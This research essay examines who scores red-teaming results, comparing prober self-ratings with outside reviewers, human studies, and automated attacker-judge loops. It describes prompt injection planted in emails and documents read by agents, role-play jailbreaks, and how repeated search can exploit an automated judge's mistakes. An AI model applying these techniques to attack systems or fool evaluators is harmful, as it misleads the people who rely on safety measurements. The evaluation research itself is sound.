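The American Psychiatric Association faced this problem when it tested the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5. According to Psychiatric News, earlier field trials had two or more raters review the same patient material, which inflates agreement because it leaves out differences in how a patient comes across on different days. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting kappas with those from the third edition's trials. The kappa for schizophrenia fell from 0.81 to 0.46, and the kappa for anxiety fell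 from 0.72 to 0.20. The change of method may account for part of the drop, but the definitions of the disorders had also changed.

Studies that repeat the interview find better agreement on average than Chmielewski and colleagues' kappa of 0.47. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 studies with 8,146 participants. The average kappa was 0.69 overall and 0.65 for mental disorders other than substance use, though results varied a great deal between studies. Chmielewski and colleagues' result supports the claim that re-scoring can hide a lot of disagreement, but the usual amount may be smaller than the difference between their 0.80 for re-scoring and 0.47 for repeated interviews.

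Repeating an interview can also make agreement look worse or better than it is. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* notes that a patient's condition may change between interviews, and that a patient who remembers the first one may try to repeat their answers or deliberately change them. A tester can avoid both problems with an AI model by restarting it before the second interview.

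Even raters who see the same evidence can disagree. Boberg and colleagues gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose from a list of 30 diagnoses for up to two cases each. No interviewer could affect the result, yet two doctors chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.48 on a scale like kappa's. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than other doctors, and years of experience made no significant difference.

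Agreement with the researchers' preferred diagnosis ranged from 94% for a case of bipolar disorder to 37% for one of schizophrenia. The doctors chose among many diagnoses without the rules of a structured interview, which probably explains much of the difference from the 0.80 for recordings. A red team that asks scorers to sort transcripts into many loosely defined kinds of harm should expect similar disagreement, even if every scorer reads the same words.

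### Speaking tests

Examiners in speaking tests usually have no financial stake in a candidate's score. The tests are still a useful comparison, because the large organizations that run them have settled on different ways of dividing the interviewing and scoring.

| Test | Who talks with the candidate | Who scores |
|---|---|---|
| IELTS | One examiner | The same examiner |
| Cambridge English exams such as B2 First | An interlocutor | A silent assessor gives detailed marks, and the interlocutor gives one overall mark |
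| ACTFL Oral Proficiency Interview | A trained tester | The tester and a second rater who listens to a recording |

In IELTS, an English test that many universities and immigration authorities accept, the examiner follows a script for 11 to 14 minutes while judging fluency, vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. In the Cambridge exams, the assessor doesn't have to keep the conversation going, which should reduce errors from divided attention. ACTFL, an American organization for language teachers, has a second rater who takes no part in the conversation and scores it afterward.

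None of these arrangements routinely gives the candidate a second conversation with a different interviewer, so they can't show how much the first interviewer helped or hindered. *Interviewer Variation and the Co-construction of Speaking Proficiency* (Brown, 2003) compares two interviews with the same candidate. The interviewers differed in how they developed topics, asked questions and responded to answers, and raters considered the candidate a more effective and willing communicator in one interview than in the other. A study of one candidate can show that such effects occur in a real test format, but not how common or large they are. Testing organizations try to limit these effects with scripts, but most red teams can't use scripts without giving up the freedom to follow a promising reply.

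Raters sometimes try to allow for the interviewer. In a study of an English test for health professionals, McNamara and Lumley (1997) found that raters tended to raise the scores of candidates whose interlocutor they considered less competent. The listeners in the mock-theft experiment, by contrast, allowed too little for the interrogator's behaviour. The difference may be because the language raters had professional training, or because a clumsy interlocutor is easier to notice than a suspicious one. Asking scorers how hard the prober pushed may help them allow for it, although they could overcorrect.

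The form of the recording affects scores too. Nakatsuhara, Inoue and Taylor (2017) had six IELTS examiners assess 36 candidates live, from audio and from video. Audio scores were significantly lower than live and video scores on every criterion. The examiners noticed more faults in both kinds of recording than they had live, but seeing the candidate on video helped them understand what the candidate meant, and they gave the faults less weight. The video scores suggest that much of the gap between live and audio scores came from what audio leaves out. Without them, the researchers might have concluded that examiners are generous to people they have just talked with. Similarly, if a red team tests a voice model and sends scorers a written transcript, the scorers can't hear a threatening or mocking tone.

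Surface and Dierdorff (2003) studied ACTFL interviews in 19 languages and found very high agreement between the raters. As with the psychiatric recordings, this is agreement about the same conversation. To find the highest level a candidate can sustain, the ACTFL tester raises the difficulty until the candidate can no longer cope. A tester who underestimates a candidate may stop too early, and the second rater will then hear no evidence of the higher level.

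ACTFL partly deals with this by letting raters declare an interview unratable if it doesn't contain enough evidence for a score. Red-team scorers could have a similar option for transcripts in which the prober gave up too soon, so that they don't have to record an inadequately tested model as having passed.

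## Ratings by people who talked to the model compared with ratings by outside readers

Red-teaming projects sometimes have outsiders re-score recorded conversations, as the depression trials did. The early Anthropic project that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022 is a well-documented example. Its models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because probers and outside readers answered the same question about the same transcripts.

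### Probers and reviewers at Anthropic

The project's 324 US-based crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on a chat assistant. Anthropic assigned them to models at random without saying which model they faced, so that nobody would push one harder because of its reputation, although some models gave evasive answers so often that workers may have learned to recognize them. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant "say something bad". The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

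Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 conversations, 500 from each of two large models, and had three reviewers rate each conversation on the same scale. The sample did not depend on the prober's verdict, so it avoided the problem of re-scoring only the successes.

| Whose ratings | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Prober and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Prober and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
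| Three reviewers only | Success or not | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement, although the last two values count as moderate on Landis and Koch's scheme. Either way, people who read the same short conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked.

Agreement rose when the prober's rating was left out, from 0.49 to 0.55 on the yes-or-no measure. These two figures allow a rough estimate of how well the reviewers agreed with the prober. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the prober. If probers and reviewers used "success" about equally often, then 0.49 is the average of the reviewers' agreement with one another (0.55) and their agreement with the prober, which works out to about 0.43.

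Something other than bias could explain that gap. The reviewers belonged to a small group of freelancers who shared a chat channel with the researchers, where they could ask questions and swap examples. The probers were mostly strangers working alone. People who discuss their work should agree more with one another than with an outsider, even if the outsider has no stake in the result and no prior belief about it.

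The kappas also don't show whether probers scored higher or lower than reviewers. If a reviewer counts 50 of 100 attacks as successes, one prober might accept those 50 and add 15 more, while another accepts only 35 of the 50 and adds none. Each disagrees with the reviewer on 15 attacks and has a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, but the first reports 65 successes and the second reports 35. The Anthropic figures therefore don't prove that red teamers exaggerate. Anthropic released the transcripts with human ratings, so researchers could have new readers score a random sample and compare the averages.

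### Self-ratings and an automated score

The probers' own ratings also differed from an automated measure on which models were safer. Anthropic tested models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and several ways of making them safer. The probers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, but on an automated "harmlessness score", one type became clearly harder to attack as it grew. That type was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its replies earn higher scores from a second model trained to predict people's preferences.

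One possible reason is that probers adjusted their standards. After ten minutes of only polite refusals, a prober may give a 4 to a mildly rude remark that they would have rated 2 if it had come from a more compliant model. The ratings would then stay level while the replies improved. The wording of the question made this a little more likely, since it was about how successful the worker had been and not how much harm the reply could do.

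Another explanation is that the automated score favoured the RLHF models. It came from the same kind of preference model that Ganguli and colleagues had used to train them, so the training had rewarded what the test measured. Larger models may learn to earn that reward more effectively, in which case the score would rise with size even if some of the improvement consisted of habits that the preference model scored highly but a human reader wouldn't care about. The published results can't separate these two explanations, and both could be partly right.

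The score also depended on the probers, because Anthropic had trained the preference model on these workers' choices between pairs of replies. Pooling thousands of choices should average out individual quirks. Choosing between two replies also avoids some of the problems with a rating scale, because a lenient worker and a strict one can agree on which reply is worse even if they disagree about whether either is bad enough to count. But pooling doesn't correct mistakes that most workers share. If few of them could tell a working recipe for a drug from a fake one, the preference model learned from their mistaken choices.

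Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between workers explained the results. They used a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for how harmful the planned attack sounded, and the main patterns held. A separate baseline can account for how pushy or lenient a worker is in general, but not for a habit of applying a lower standard to AI models that are harder to attack.

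### When another person has to confirm the error

Some projects count an attempt to fool a model as successful only if other people confirm it. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write examples that a language model would get wrong, then had other people check whether the model was wrong. Their results show how many of the writers' claims the checkers confirmed.

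The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A worker received a passage and one of those three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would label wrongly. One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", intending it to be definitely incorrect, and the model labelled it definitely correct.

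Two verifiers then labelled the statement for themselves. If both agreed with the writer, the error counted. If only one agreed, a third person broke the tie. This happened with the melee weapons, where one verifier thought the passage left the question open and the third person sided with the writer.

| Round | Errors claimed | Errors confirmed | Share of claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
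| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 51% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all the examples workers wrote. Across the project, about half of the claimed errors failed the check.

Ordinary mistakes can produce this result even if the writers are neither careless nor dishonest. Suppose that writers mislabel 10% of their examples and that the model answers 90% of all examples correctly. The model will contradict the writer on 9% of examples because the writer was wrong (0.10 × 0.90) and on another 9% because the model was wrong (0.90 × 0.10). Half of the writers' claims that the model erred are then false. The real figures are similar, with 9.0% of examples rejected and 9.5% confirmed. In two older datasets whose writers were not trying to fool a model, individual checkers disagreed with the writer's label about 15% of the time.

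As with the California actors' checklist errors, such mistakes distort the results more when real failures are rare. In Nie and colleagues' project, the models grew stronger each round because they trained on the earlier examples. Between the first and third rounds, the claimed error rate fell by 41% and the confirmed rate by 53%, so anyone relying on the writers' claims would have underestimated the improvement.

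Nobody verified the examples that the model appeared to get right, and in some of these the writer and the model must have made the same mistake. Verification could therefore only lower the error rate, so the confirmed 9.5% may be somewhat too low. Nie and colleagues also report kappas of about 0.7 between writers and verifiers, but they calculated these on test sets containing only verified examples, so the kappas provide little information about the disputed ones.

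Dynabench, a public platform for collecting such examples, extended the approach to other tasks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe its aim as finding examples that a model will misclassify "but that another person will not", so a second person's agreement is part of what it means to fool the model. They report confirmed error rates between 33% and 44% on four tasks, including question answering and detecting hate speech. They don't report the rates that writers had claimed, so there is no way to calculate how many claims survived. (Their 33% for language inference is also hard to reconcile with Nie and colleagues' 9.5%, since the older project supplied nearly all of the examples. It may describe only the newest round.)

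All four tasks involve choosing a label or picking out a phrase, so there is usually a right answer for the verifier to find. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended writing is harder, because it is less clear what would count as fooling the model. They suggest, among other things, asking the annotator whether the generated text is good enough. If that annotator is also trying to fool the model, the same person is again both probing and scoring it. Red teaming a chatbot is almost entirely open-ended writing, so this is a considerable limitation.

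### Paying for confirmed claims

Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only when other people confirmed the error. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) describes a looser arrangement, in which workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions, plus $0.15 for each one the model got wrong. A worker's pay doubled if the model got all five wrong. The model's answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with the worker's own, so a worker could earn the bonus by giving a bad answer to an easy question.

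To guard against this, the researchers had a separate group of workers validate the examples. They also checked a small fraction themselves, and discarded everything a worker had written if at least a fifth of the checked examples were wrong. But these checks did more to protect the data than to change the incentive for any one question.

Tying pay to confirmation seems the better design, though neither project varied its pay at random, so they can't show how much difference it makes. It doesn't eliminate false claims, since half of Nie and colleagues' claims failed under that rule. Part of the reason may be that writers lost little by making a false claim. The job ended as soon as the model's answer differed from the intended label. Until then, the worker had to keep writing new statements, up to a limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. A tired worker on the third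 try could submit something doubtful, lose a bonus they might never have earned, and move on.

A red team that pays for confirmed failures should therefore also look at what happens after a claimed failure is rejected. Sending the prober back to the same goal would remove the reward for giving up early and restart a search that a false success had cut short.

### Harmful images and disputed stereotypes

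Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition held in 2023, used outside raters to score a more subjective kind of failure. Participants looked for prompts that seem innocent but lead an image generator to produce something harmful. "Sleeping horse in ketchup", for example, may produce what looks like a dead horse in blood. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that each prompt returned up to 12 images from several unnamed models, and the participant chose a harmful one and described the harm. Five raters from a group of 14 professionals trained in safety annotation then answered the same questions about each of roughly 1,500 submissions.

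Participants had submitted every one of these images as harmful, but for about 29% of them, at least three of the five raters called the image safe. The competition also required the prompt to look harmless, and the raters often thought it didn't. Combining the published figures shows that only about 31% of submissions had both a prompt that most raters considered safe and an image that they did not. The rest did not meet the competition's definition of success, usually because of the prompt rather than the image.

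These figures are not enough to show that probers exaggerate, because the raters saw only what participants had chosen to submit. Participants had tried about 12,000 different prompts, and no human rater looked at the images they did not submit, some of which were probably harmful too.

The differences between kinds of harm are more informative.

| Kind of harm | Participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
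|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate symbols or harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |

Outside raters and participants may not have applied a label to the same images, even where their totals are similar. Even so, their totals for sexual images nearly match, while the number of images labeled as stereotyped falls from 407 for participants to 3 for raters. Selection alone can't explain such a large difference, because participants selected both kinds of image in the same way. Raters also sometimes saw harm where participants hadn't. At least one rater reported hate symbols or harassment in 119 images, while participants reported them in 36.

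Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds shape what they regard as a stereotype, and say the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. The participants may also have had better evidence, because they saw the whole set of images while the raters judged one prompt and one image at a time. One picture of a poor Somali man is weak evidence of a stereotype, since some Somali men are poor, but it would be much stronger evidence if all 12 pictures for "a Somali man" showed poverty. If this explanation is right, many of the 404 missing stereotypes were real, but the raters couldn't detect them from single images. A red team could test this by showing the full set of images to a second group of raters.

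The scoring rules may have made the problem worse. A participant earned a fifth of a point for each rater who called the prompt safe and the image unsafe. This encouraged participants to submit failures that other people would recognize, which is mostly good. But a participant who noticed that stereotypes earned no points would sensibly switch to nudity, and the competition would then collect fewer examples of the harm that outside raters were worst at recognizing.

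*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reuses some of this material. In 36% of its prompt-image pairs, the original participant said "unsafe" and every professional rater said "safe". This figure could easily mislead because the dataset contains far more disputed pairs than the competition did. In the competition as a whole, about half of the pairs had the support of at least four of the five raters.

### Judging a conversation without taking part in it

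None of these comparisons shows who was right when the prober and the outsider disagreed. In a Turing test, a person chats by text with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human or a machine. The experimenters know which it was, so they can check each judgment.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students read 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment of this kind. The original interrogators had correctly judged whether their partner was a human or an AI 64.8% of the time. The students were right 48.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They took the most convincing version of GPT-4 for a human 78% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, while the interrogators had been fooled by it about half the time.

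This is the strongest evidence so far in favour of the prober's judgement. A plausible explanation is that interrogators can follow up on an odd answer, ask about something they happen to know well, and notice how long the replies take. Readers have only the questions that somebody else found useful. The two groups agreed on 55% of transcripts, not far above the 50% expected from unrelated judges with those accuracies. The readers apparently judged on largely different grounds from the interrogators, rather than reaching the same conclusions with a few extra mistakes.

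However, the groups also differed in ways unrelated to taking part. The experimenters recruited the interrogators through social media, whereas the readers were psychology students who each judged 50 transcripts for course credit. The interrogators may have been more interested in the task or more familiar with chatbots. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. The students still recognized ELIZA, a crude chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time, which is some evidence that they weren't just careless.

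The transcripts also contained evidence that the students didn't use. Rathi and colleagues ran a small language model over the same conversations to measure how much more likely each message was than slightly altered versions of it. This method classified 69% of the partners correctly, a little better than the interrogators did. The figure is probably too high, because they chose the cut-off using the same 500 transcripts. Still, it suggests that an outsider with the right tool can sometimes detect what an ordinary reader misses.

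Readers did worse on longer transcripts, even though these gave them more to judge from. Interrogators could stop early and probably did so when an answer had made them sure, so the short transcripts may have contained the most telling exchanges. In red teaming, too, a transcript looks unusually clear if the prober stopped when convinced, and is long and muddled if the prober never found anything decisive.

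How far this result applies to red teaming depends on what is being rated. If the question is whether a reply names a chemical and a quantity, the log gives an outside reader everything the prober had. A Turing test requires a judgment about what lies behind the text, as does a test of whether a model is hiding an ability or merely playing along with a fictional scenario. In these cases, a prober who chose each message for a reason may understand the answers better than an outside reader. But the prober can also be confidently wrong. The interrogators misjudged more than a third of their partners.

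Giving outside readers more of the session might narrow the gap between their ratings and the prober's. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) represents each session as an "interaction trace", a record of how the person worked with the model. A red team could give its scorers something similar, with the prober's abandoned attempts, the time each reply took and a note on why the prober asked each question. The notes would have to leave out the prober's verdict to keep the scoring blind.

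### Scorers who belong to the targeted group

The disputed stereotypes also raise the question of whether people who have experienced a form of prejudice should judge it in their own tests. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans look down on. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce contempt for people like them, then judged their own attacks.

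Of 82 attacks, participants called 52 successful and 16 unsuccessful. They marked the other 14 as too ambiguous to judge, an option the researchers had added to a standard scale. This option seems worth copying because it shows how much the doubtful cases affect the success rate, which is 63% if none of them count as successes and 80% if all of them do. Participants also had to explain each verdict and mark the decisive part of the reply, so another person could check their reasoning.

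Only the participants scored the attacks, and an outside reader might have wanted a stricter standard for some of them. The most common tactic was to give the chatbot a prejudiced role, which participants counted as successful in 26 of 37 attacks. In one prompt, a participant told ChatGPT that it was interviewing a graduate of a regional university and was about to make a sarcastic remark to belittle them. The remark may be hurtful and draw on stereotypes, but complying is weak evidence that the chatbot would behave that way unprompted. The same is true when a model is asked to play a deceptive AI.

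Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at bringing out the model's prejudice, recognized it more readily, or counted milder remarks as successes. Because they scored their own attacks, the ratings can't show which of these explains the correlation.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people from a targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. This supports their case for involving such people, because a panel without them may miss subtle insults. But it doesn't mean each of them has to score their own attacks. Their knowledge comes from having lived with the prejudice, so one graduate of a regional university could score another's transcripts. Chemists could likewise score each other's transcripts. The scorer would lack only what the prober learned during that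 particular conversation.

Distress may be another reason to share the scoring with people who did not talk to the model. Participants' distress rose sharply over the session, and they came away thinking that others regard their group less highly. An upset person might score a borderline remark more harshly, or might stop noticing mild remarks after an hour of worse ones. Kim and colleagues did not measure either effect.

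### Who labels attacks in practice

The arguments over probers and outside readers can seem a little remote from current research, where a machine often gives the score. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that, among the 22 practitioners interviewed, language models and automated classifiers had become the standard way to decide whether an attack had worked. Only eight reported any human evaluation or inspection.

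One of those eight hired anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check whether an automatic classifier was good enough to trust, while admitting that such workers may rush. Others asked students or collaborators. Most had no particular criteria for choosing scorers, though one who described the scorers mentioned their degrees and good English. Some didn't produce a full set of human labels. One practitioner read a sample of the outputs to get a sense of how the model was behaving, then used what he saw to adjust the attack.

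Asking a collaborator to score the attack formally separates the roles, but the collaborator may want it to work as much as the prober does, particularly if both their names will be on the paper. A Mechanical Turk worker has no such stake, but probably can't tell whether instructions for making poison gas would work. One practitioner said that judging such instructions requires professionals. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, so for dangerous technical subjects they seem to have had no prober or scorer with the relevant knowledge.

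The practitioners also described disagreements that changing the scorer would not settle. One had moved between countries with different drug laws and wasn't sure whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a published test set because he disagreed with their labels. Several struggled with replies that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Here the prober and the outsider may each be applying their own standard correctly, so the project needs a written rule more than another opinion.

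The interviews are a poor guide to practice inside AI companies, because only three of the 22 practitioners came from industry and fifteen were doctoral students. The published account also doesn't report how many of them scored their own attacks, so it can't show how common this is, even among academics.

The prober's judgement can enter an automated score. One practitioner read the model's outputs himself to look for patterns, then wrote instructions for a stronger language model to score them. Another built his own evaluator and used it alongside two existing methods. Someone who designs an attack, reads the results and then writes the scoring instructions has a good deal of influence over which doubtful replies count, even if a language model gives every score.

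## Automated tests in which one model attacks and judges

In many automated tests, language models both write the attacks and score the replies. Researchers usually call the prober the attacker and the scorer the judge. The attacker receives a goal and writes a probe, the target model answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the judge marks the answer a success, the software records it and moves on to the next goal. Otherwise the attacker receives the verdict, often with the judge's reasons, and tries again until the attempts run out.

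The attacker receives the judge's verdicts, so a wrong verdict can misdirect later probes or end the search early, just as a human prober's misreading can.

### Three ways the roles can overlap

The roles of attacker and judge overlap most when one model performs both in a single conversation. When it judges, its context includes its own plan, its earlier attempts and its reasons for expecting success. This setup most resembles a person scoring their own attack, and it leaves room for both anchoring and self-confirmation.

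The same model can also attack and judge in separate calls. The judge then receives only the goal, the scoring criteria and what the target did, so the attacker's plan can't bias its scores. But the model has the same knowledge and the same gaps in both calls. If it wrongly classes some instructions as workable, it may write probes to obtain them and then score them as dangerous.

The loosest kind of overlap is when the attacker and judge are different but related models. They may come from the same company, or one may have been trained on text that the other wrote. Related models probably share some blind spots, but readers can't tell how many from the models' names.

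The judge can also be related to the target, which may lead it to rate the target's replies too leniently and report too few failures. This is the opposite of the error that occurs when the judge shares the attacker's wrong criterion for success and reports too many.

### Claude Haiku as attacker and judge

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests whether AI agents can be misled by text that an outsider has planted in the emails, documents and customer records they read. The same model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the planted text and judged whether the attack had worked. It made up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios and gave each attempt a verdict of success, partial or fail. The published attack success rates, which count partial verdicts as successes, ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

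To find out whether Haiku was generous to its own attacks, Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-judge 178 stored attempts.

| Haiku's verdict | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: partial | GPT-5.4: fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Partial | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Fail | 0 | 11 | 75 |

The judges agreed on whether there was any harm in 92.1% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.842. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm and Haiku did not. The success rate across all attempts would be 56% under GPT-5.4's scoring, compared with 52% under Haiku's. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that using Haiku as its own judge did not inflate their results.

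That reading is reasonable, but it rests on only 14 disagreements. If the two judges were equally likely to be the harsher one, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. All 11 of the extra harms were partial. When only full successes are counted, the difference between the judges reverses, with 65 for Haiku and 62 for GPT-5.4.

A more basic problem with the sample is that Haiku was the target as well as the attacker and judge. As judge, it could have favored its own attacks and its own replies equally, and the two errors would have cancelled out. Re-judging a run in which another company's model was the target would avoid this. Haiku can't have wrongly cleared its own replies very often, though, because it judged the attacks successful in 79.5% of scenarios, one of the highest rates in the benchmark.

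The judges also had a fairly easy job, because each scenario's criteria specify something concrete to look for, such as a message sent to a particular address. Like a standardized patient's checklist, such criteria leave much less to interpretation than asking whether a reply is harmful. Two judges might therefore agree less often in a test of harmful advice.

### What re-judging could not test

GPT-5.4 judged transcripts of attacks that Haiku had written using Haiku's own feedback. This could show whether each attack had worked, but not what Haiku would have tried next if the feedback had come from GPT-5.4. Testing that requires rerunning the attack process with a different judge, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 49 pairs of prober and scorer.

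In this benchmark, the judge's feedback probably had a limited effect. About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt, before the attacker received a verdict. In a separate comparison on 96 scenarios, retrying alone raised the success rate by 13.6 points over a single attempt, and rewriting the attack in response to feedback added another 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.3-point gain runs from −4 to +21, so the feedback may have made no difference.

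Haiku also influenced which scenarios the benchmark included. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded during development. This left 648, which they cut to 258 by limiting how many could come from each combination of software and attack type. The tests reached their time limit after 215 scenarios.

Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge that this selection makes the success rates too high, so they rely on the ranking of the models instead. But the selection can also affect the ranking. Choosing scenarios that Haiku had failed should raise Haiku's rate more than that of a model with different weaknesses, much as replaying old successful prompts makes a new model look safer. Part of the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet may therefore come from the selection, but probably not all of it, because Sonnet also did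 far better than the OpenAI and Google models, whose failures weren't used to choose the scenarios. The lowest success rate among the OpenAI and Google models was 63.7%.

A second judge can't detect this problem however carefully it reads, because the discarded scenarios aren't in the transcripts.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. A judge may do this because text like its own is more predictable to it, and it rates predictable text higher. Preference leakage is a similar bias that arises through training. If model B learned from text that model A wrote, B may have picked up some of A's habits, and A may then rate B's answers too highly because of them. The harmlessness score in the early Anthropic project may have favoured the RLHF models in a similar way.

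Both biases are easiest to picture when a judge compares the quality of two answers. In red teaming, the judge scores the target's reply, so the most direct effect would be a lower failure rate for a target related to the judge. Why a judge would favour a related attacker is less obvious, because it isn't grading the attacker's writing. That overlap seems more likely to inflate a result when both models apply the same mistaken standard of success.

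Researchers can look for favouritism by having judges from two companies each score models from both. The following failure rates are invented.

| | Company A's model | Company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's judge | 30% | 40% |
| Company B's judge | 36% | 34% |

The first judge puts B's model 10 points above A's, and the second puts it 2 points below. A judge that was only strict would raise both models' rates by a similar amount, so strictness doesn't explain the 12-point difference. If the two judges are equally biased, each is lowering its own company's rate by 6 points. Averaging the judges would then give a fair comparison, 33% against 37%, although both rates would be too low.

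Even this pattern wouldn't prove favouritism. Companies have different ideas of how a model should behave, and each may train its judge and target to follow the same policy. A judge that applied that policy consistently could still approve of its own company's model more often.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), two judges scored about 150 simulated conversations with Claude Opus 4.8, partly on whether it had put a user's wishes ahead of its deployer's instructions. Claude Opus 5 never scored this problem above 4 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 5 or higher 17 times, typically in transcripts where Opus 5 judged the model's conduct admirable. Opus 5 may have been lenient toward a closely related model, or it may have applied a different standard for when a model should side with the user. Testing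 whether the gap reverses when the target is an OpenAI model would help distinguish these explanations.

The available figures don't suggest that using the same model as attacker and judge inflates results by much. GPT-5.4 found slightly more harm than Haiku did, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, using one model in both roles did not raise the average failure rate. Neither study had enough data to rule out a modest bias.

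### Searching until the judge says yes

A judge can inflate a result even if it is not biased towards either side, because repeated attempts find the judge's mistakes as well as real failures. This happens even when the attack isn't designed to exploit those mistakes.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a simple version of this effect. They wanted their simulated conversations to look like real use, so they had the target model compare them with real transcripts and pick the more realistic of each pair. In one experiment, they generated several versions of each conversation and selected the one that won most often. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the selected versions won 25.8% of the comparisons used to select them but 17.6% of new ones. Conversations generated without this selection won 8.9%, so about half of the apparent gain was luck. For Opus 4.8, the selected versions won 4.6% of the original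 comparisons and 1.6% of the new ones, no better than the 2.0% for unselected conversations.

The same model judged both sets of comparisons, so the fresh judgements removed the effect of luck but not any mistake that the judge makes every time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines mistakes of that more persistent kind. Its researchers ran five types of attack on four open models, used an automated judge to pick out apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the published counts, the labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless replies, but it also reports that the mildest labels were the most common, which fits the counts.) Their standard for harm wasn't especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful and could count instructions that wouldn't work.

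In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 tries per request, appeared to have the highest success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. This correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. It is too harsh when an attack collects many flagged replies to the same request, because at least one of them may well be real. The correction can also only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had rejected.

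Evidence that attacks adapt to a judge's errors is weaker. One attack was run with and without a judge's feedback guiding the search. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored 0.64 at telling harmful replies from harmless ones when the attack used no feedback and 0.48 when it did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is consistent with feedback leading the search toward misleading replies, but it comes from one judge and one model. Across the attacks, the scores judges gave did not rise consistently as the search went on, though they should have if the attacks were getting better at fooling the judges. Repeated sampling explains the inflated rates better.

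The "coin flip" in the title refers to the accuracy of four other judges, which averaged between 50 and 60 percent on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. This set makes judges look worse than they would on ordinary transcripts, because one judge had already mistaken every harmless reply in it for a harmful one. Most failed attacks produce an obvious refusal, which is much easier to score. But a loop that searches for replies its judge will score as harmful also selects harmless replies that the judge gets wrong, so the low accuracy is a good reason for caution about the successes such a loop records.

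### Changing the judge and nothing else

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and replies the same and changed only the scorer. They used Garak, an open-source tool that runs collections of prepared attacks and scores most of them with simple rules, such as looking for certain words. They then had Grok 4.1 score the same replies. Its scores differed from those of Garak's scorers on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

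Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference to estimate which scorer was right. Within the 22 categories, its scores matched Grok's on 89% of replies and those of Garak's scorers on 72%. In the category with the most disagreement, its scores matched those of Garak's scorer only 2% of the time. The largest disagreements therefore come more from crude rules than from differences between two capable judges.

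The 89% is agreement between two language models, which could be making the same mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This makes widespread shared error unlikely in these tests, though each category had only a handful of human labels. In four categories, the original scorers agreed with the reference more often than Grok did.

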